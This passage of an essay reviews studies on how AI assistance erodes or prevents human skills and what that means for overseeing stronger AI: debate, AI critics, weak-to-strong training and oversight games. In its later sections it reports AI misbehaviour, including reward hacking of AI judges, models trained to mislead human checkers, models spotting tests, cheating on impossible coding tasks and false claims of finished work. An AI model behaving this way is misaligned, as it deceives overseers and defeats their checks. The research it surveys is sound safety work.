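The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), or about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused when it is off. After only three months, such a change in attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge.

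However, the patients changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients were slightly younger, and younger people have far fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. But they couldn't fully adjust for the reason for referral, which was unknown for 37% of the patients. They also had no record of how long each examination took, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors had looked less carefully.

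The table's third row is another reason for caution. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight points. If the Polish doctors had lost only their unaided skill, we would expect the tool to make up for most of the loss. Instead, doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or perhaps the doctors paid less attention whether the tool was on or off. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance.

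A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. This study wasn't randomised either, and one hospital may not be typical. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. The Polish result is therefore a warning that needs to be tested more rigorously, for example in the randomised crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues recommend.

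### Learning with an AI that gives answers

Researchers have better evidence about learners, because they can randomly decide who gets AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the set-up as about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised maths problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives the results for both versions:

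| Students' AI | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Hints only | 127% better | No detectable difference |

The hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but they didn't measurably improve exam results. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning much faster than usual.

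In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower on average and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

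The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to checking AI's work. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
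| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts finished almost as quickly as those who delegated everything to it, and learned far more. They scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

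### Newer trials

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, people practised fractions for a few minutes with or without GPT-5, then tried three problems alone. Those who had used AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was wider in a reading test, where the scores were 76% and 89%.

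In the fractions experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65% on the final problems. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, which makes it less likely that those who asked for answers were just weaker students. However, both groups did the final problems immediately after losing the AI, and their pay didn't depend on the result, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance or low effort rather than poorer learning.

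Two trials that Fan describes tested people after a longer delay, with conflicting results. In one, with 120 participants, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores on supervised tests by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. Again, people who had asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them did not.

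The pattern also appears outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers on a commercial maths platform. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones.

AI assistance doesn't always harm learning. Professional Go players improved by studying with programs far stronger than themselves, perhaps because they still had to choose every move alone in a match. Yao similarly argues that chess computers replaced a player's opponent but not the player's thinking.

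### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Fan distinguishes between using existing skills and forming new ones. Yao describes a three-month trial with patent lawyers that suggests why this distinction matters. The lawyers drafted better documents with AI. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than colleagues who had never had it, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Compared with juniors who had worked without AI, more of them did well and more did badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI's drafts and others had relied on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

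The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may be able to relearn it, while one who never learned may not. Their article, which the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) summarises, gives the example of trainees listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. They used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from the embarrassment of what they had missed. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

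When newcomers fail to learn how to check results, the loss of checkers is also harder to notice and slower to reverse. Suppose a field has 900 people who can check its results, and 30 of them retire each year. If newcomers stopped learning the skill today, 600 checkers would remain after ten years, and published work might look as good as ever. If the field noticed the problem only then, and training took ten years, only 300 would remain by the time the first new checkers were ready.

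Some skills aren't worth saving. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes him as saying that 15 or 20 years later, "they don't need to open the belly". Surgeons could by then handle many of the emergencies with better technology too. Mathematicians may likewise no longer need to check routine algebra by hand. This argument is weaker for the skill of catching a machine's errors, which people can't safely give up until something else catches those errors reliably.

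### Practice, prediction and planted errors

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if they can't. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots sometimes fly manually.

The colonoscopy studies accidentally tested whether regular practice preserves unaided skill. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. The Japanese hospital kept AI out of half its rooms, and its unaided rate did not fall. Either regular practice isn't always enough to preserve the skill, or something else caused the Polish decline. Neither study can show how much practice helps, because neither had a group of doctors who always used AI.

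Tests without AI can at least show who has the skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site where people can use AI without supervision. Users whose practice records suggested heavier AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points than others, a small difference. Yao found no clear penalty among those who had also reached major contests that ban AI, probably because the qualifying rounds had screened out people who let AI do the work. The practice records are ambiguous because one supposed sign of AI use was solving problems at the first attempt, which good programmers also do.

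Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In a study that Yao cites, doctors thought more critically when an AI system contradicted their own assessment than when it agreed. They can only notice a contradiction if they have already made an assessment. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathetic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, a very large effect. The result supports trying first and getting feedback afterwards, but the trial didn't compare answering first with seeing the answer first. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also recommends making an attempt before getting AI help, but it bases this on how people used the AI and didn't test the rule itself.

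Too little help can also fail. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, who often didn't revise their work when they received only questions to reflect on. Those who also received specific advice revised more than twice as often.

The third remedy is to plant errors in the machine's work and see whether people find them. Planted errors would give checkers the prompt feedback they rarely get when real errors are scarce. They would also measure the checkers' skill, as they did in the BMJ's test of its reviewers. The measurement is rough unless the test includes many planted errors. A scientist who finds 15 out of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

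Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. People might object less if they knew a supervisor had planted the errors and were told afterwards which ones. Her other warning, that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, is harder to answer. Before 2023, someone planting errors in KataGo's games would hardly have thought of large rings of stones. Measuring a skill also doesn't guarantee that people will acquire it, since the BMJ's reviewers barely improved with training.

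### What nobody has tested in science

None of these studies followed research scientists. The participants were mostly students, doctors, programmers and members of the public, and most of the experiments lasted from minutes to a few months. A scientist takes years to learn which results look suspicious, and often waits years to find out whether a suspicion was right.

It is also unclear whether people must be able to do a piece of research to check it. Bainbridge thought that useful knowledge comes only from practice with feedback, and the programmers who fixed their own errors became better at finding them. But the two highest-scoring AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial had let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. Two people are very little evidence, but perhaps future scientists could learn to check AI's work by studying it closely instead of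 producing their own.

Universities could test this by randomly assigning doctoral students to two groups. One would attempt research problems before seeing an AI solution, and the other would study the solution from the start. A year later, both groups would look for planted errors in unfamiliar papers without AI. If the students who studied solutions from the start found as many errors as the others, people could learn to check science without first learning to do it.

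## What does this imply for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors?

Doctors and programmers check a machine's work to catch mistakes before they do harm. People who supervise AI systems also shape those systems, because developers train them on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the developer ends up training the model on their mistakes.

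Evidence from games and science suggests that when a machine is much better than people, they add little as the final judge of every answer. They may add more by setting goals, auditing samples, looking for blind spots and questioning the scoring function. Experiments with language models now support part of this view. The rest is an analogy with a serious weakness, because a model in training, unlike a chess engine, may learn to adjust its answers to please the person checking them.

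### Sandwiching

If an AI system were more capable than every expert, nobody could grade the answers its supervisors accepted. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a model that is more capable than the participants but less capable than some experts. The participants try to get good answers with the model's help but not the experts'. The experts then grade the results, and the researchers revise the supervision method and try again.

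*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered two sets of hard questions by conversing with a language model. This simple strategy worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias*, which tested two simple oversight methods and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, participants researched the AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

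Recchia and colleagues want researchers to check whether a method does better than accepting the model's answer. That is the test for synergy, and a method that fails it adds nothing to accuracy. Sandwiching also faces what the 2025 preprint of *Confirmation bias* calls a "dependency trap". People want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need expert judgement to know whether the AI is reliable. Sandwiching is therefore practice, and its lessons may not carry over to a system that no expert can grade.

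### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides who is right. Suppose one system presents a 1,000-line calculation with a mistake in line 412. The judge would probably never find the mistake alone, but the other system can point to it, so the judge has only one line to check. The method works if defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

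In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long story, but later debates did when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study without hidden texts. Its 507 participants each answered a question about one of ten unfamiliar scientific or technical topics, and about half started with a false belief. In the debate groups, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each, and the participants answered again. In a comparison group, the researchers assigned a single copy an answer to argue for, whether or not it was right.

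| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Person, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |

The improvement among people is unlikely to be luck, but the debate group had only about 90 individual judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than a coin toss. Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time overall after the debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

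The AI judges in the table mostly knew the answer before the debate began. Anyone who wanted only correct answers would have asked one of them instead of a person, so the debate augmented people's judgment but showed no sign of synergy. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because the researchers made sure that many of them started with false beliefs. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold such beliefs half the time, its accuracy began at 52% and debate didn't raise it. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%. People were therefore more willing than some AI judges to abandon a false belief, which is valuable in a judge.

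### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes critics that OpenAI trained to review code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But the critics also invented bugs. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as critics alone and invented fewer, so the people helped by filtering out false alarms.

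Researchers have since put critics into training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems and used a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was right, without seeing the correct answer. The solver received a reward of 0.75 if six of the eight votes went to it.

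In the version without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its score. In the version with a critic, the same model also argued against each solution and received the share of the votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer in this version. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

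The critic could also hack the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words or less fixed this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. They think training with debate will probably lead to a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players. They also cite Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

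### A weak teacher for a strong student

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future AI system. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student it trains, and C is the same student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, its student scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 80%, then PGR = (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

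A student can overtake its teacher because it already has a lot of knowledge about the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced the method, explains that the teacher's labels only need to bring out this knowledge, and that a good student should disagree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong. But the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a poor teacher limits the student's performance, and that a student trained for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

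In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve the method. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing techniques and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, several times what two people can work in a week, but the difference in results is still large.

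Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports how well the agents' methods worked elsewhere. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. One of the top methods gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system.

The agents also had help that no supervisor of a superhuman system would have. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents couldn't see the correct labels but could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from those labels. The agents were therefore using feedback from the correct labels to search for a method that works without such labels.

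### Oversight on an Elo scale

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, faced an opponent, Houdini, that tried to evade it. They used the results to give each model one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. The usual Elo formula then gives the Guard's chance of winning from the two players' ratings.

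Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap means users would prefer the higher-scoring model about ten times out of 11.

The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance overall. The table shows the estimated success rates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

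| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games. The ranking means little, though, because guessing gives a judge the right answer half the time in a debate but hardly ever wins the other games. Debate at this gap was almost no better than guessing.

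The change in ratings with general ability is more useful for choosing an oversight method. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, so improvements in AI favoured the overseer. In Backdoor Code, improvements favoured the attacker, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for oversight methods in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

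These success rates come from lines fitted to simple games, and a chain of real checks may not behave like a series of independent games. All the players were AI models from early 2025 or earlier, prompted to act deceptively. Nobody knows where a person would fall on the scale. A single scale can also be misleading, as KataGo's losses to a novice-level adversary showed.

### Learning to please the checker

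Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment on how a model's training affects the people who check its work in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

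After training, people approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong work that people accepted, or the false positive rate, rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The story model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model, which was rewarded for passing two simple tests, wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests people tried.

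A later investigation, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that this experiment's training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program that gave the rewards never saw the stories at all. The model could therefore only learn to sound right. When the investigators repeated one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

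Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that real checkers also lack the time to read everything. This is a fair point about the reward, but it doesn't explain why the model should be unable to read the story. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is better evidence that training can exploit a weak judge. Their solver saw every problem in full and could have earned its reward honestly, but without a critic it learned to win votes for wrong answers. But the judge was an AI model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit people.

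### Better uses of people's time

The best-supported advice is not to make people the final judge of every answer. Shi, Xu and their colleagues found no reliable way to use people's answers to correct a language model's errors in their experiments, though specialists may do better than those participants. A human veto may still be worthwhile where it prevents a rare disaster.

Some direct evidence supports having people set the direction of the work. Anthropic's agents made much more progress when researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon settled on similar ideas. But giving them a detailed workflow held them back. Anthropic suggests that the agents' many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuition for which ideas will work. If so, people's hunches about individual ideas may matter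 less than their ability to keep the search varied. However, the agents worked on a single problem with a clear score, and a program might supply varied starting points just as well.

The same study supports having people question the scoring function. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of making predictions. The researchers recognised these tricks and disqualified the results, much as biochemists had recognised Foldit's absurd proteins, but they may have missed other tricks.

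Auditing random samples of an AI system's answers is a good way to estimate common faults but is nearly useless for catching rare disasters. If 1% of the answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If the auditor notices only 30% of the errors, about the rate for the BMJ's reviewers, she needs a sample of about 1,000 for the same chance of finding one. For errors that occur once in 10,000 answers, even a perfect auditor would need a sample of about 30,000. Random audits also depend on auditors who have kept their skills, and people don't need to audit where an exact check, such as a formal proof, is available.

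Finding rare failures takes a deliberate search. A program trained to attack KataGo exploited its weakness with rings, and people who studied the program's games then explained the weakness. Developers could likewise train AI systems to attack a model and have people work out what the successful attacks have in common. This analogy from Go gets some support from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the critic exposed mistakes that the judge would have missed, but people played no part in that process.

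### Where the analogy fails

Go, chess and Lean have agreed rules, and laboratories could eventually test designs from Foldit and Eterna. Much of the work that people most want to supervise can't be checked in either way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It gives the example of deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Developers can't test this by putting the system in a position to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system.

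People with no independent check on their judgements may never learn which were right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions their intuitions deserve little trust. Mistakes are also more serious than in Go. KataGo could lose thousands of games to an adversary, and its developers could use those games to train it. If a developer releases a dangerous AI system because a safety assessment was wrong, the harm it causes could be the first clear evidence of the error.

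The other major difference is that the output of chess engines and folding programs doesn't depend on who checks it. Edwards's engine would have evaluated his bishop move the same way however carefully he checked it. But training a model on a checker's approval rewards it for exploiting any mistake the checker reliably makes. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

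The adversary that learned to beat KataGo may be the closest match to such a model in the five records. The human supervisor here is in KataGo's position. She may judge ordinary answers very well and still have blind spots that appear only when a system trains against her. KataGo's developers retrained it on the attacks, but new attacks still succeeded, and people are much harder to retrain. The comparison may be too gloomy, because the adversary was trained only to win, while developers also train models in other ways and can stop when they see signs of trouble.

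Supervisors of AI also have advantages that a chess player facing an engine lacks. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, study its internal activity and change its training. They can also use other models to help. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models before late 2025 to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their written reasoning and look for attempted misuse.

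### Should people judge the answers or the checkers?

Some researchers want to improve human judgement and keep it at the centre of oversight. Carro and colleagues argue that their results favour human judges and cast doubt on fully automated training. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for "amplified oversight", which combines human and AI judgement so that people can still evaluate complex work. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that people prefer. If that is the goal, people still have to supply the standard, even when an AI judge can predict what they want.

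Other researchers expect AI to do most of the checking, because people are too slow and too few. They would have people test the AI checkers and review the most important results. Anthropic's April study supports this view, since its agents produced experiments far faster than people could have. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems had also outperformed experienced human researchers at finding ways to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, as measured by safety benchmarks. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, says the alignment problem "increasingly looks solvable".

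Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people would notice if automated safety research went wrong, even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. An AI system trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Its mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and its arguments may become too hard for people to follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of early 2026 models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. People catch many such errors today because the tasks are still fairly easy to check.

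Using several AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of serious errors. Together they miss 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that when copies of the small model Qwen3 voted as a jury, their errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they always failed together. Stronger models had a correlation of about 0.7. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

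Human judges have shared biases too, so this isn't a decisive argument for human juries. But people who test AI checkers should measure whether the checkers fail on the same cases. They can do this by planting known errors, including kinds that weren't in any checker's training data.

The two sides disagree less about today's systems than about what happens when people can no longer check the answers. A developer can test an AI checker on problems people have solved, but has to trust it on problems they haven't. In Anthropic's experiments, success carried over unevenly to other settings. Its agents' best method worked very well on maths but only moderately on coding, and the one method tried at full scale brought no clear gain. The researchers could measure the loss in each case because they had an answer key. Without one, they would have had to rely on the 0.97 from the original task.
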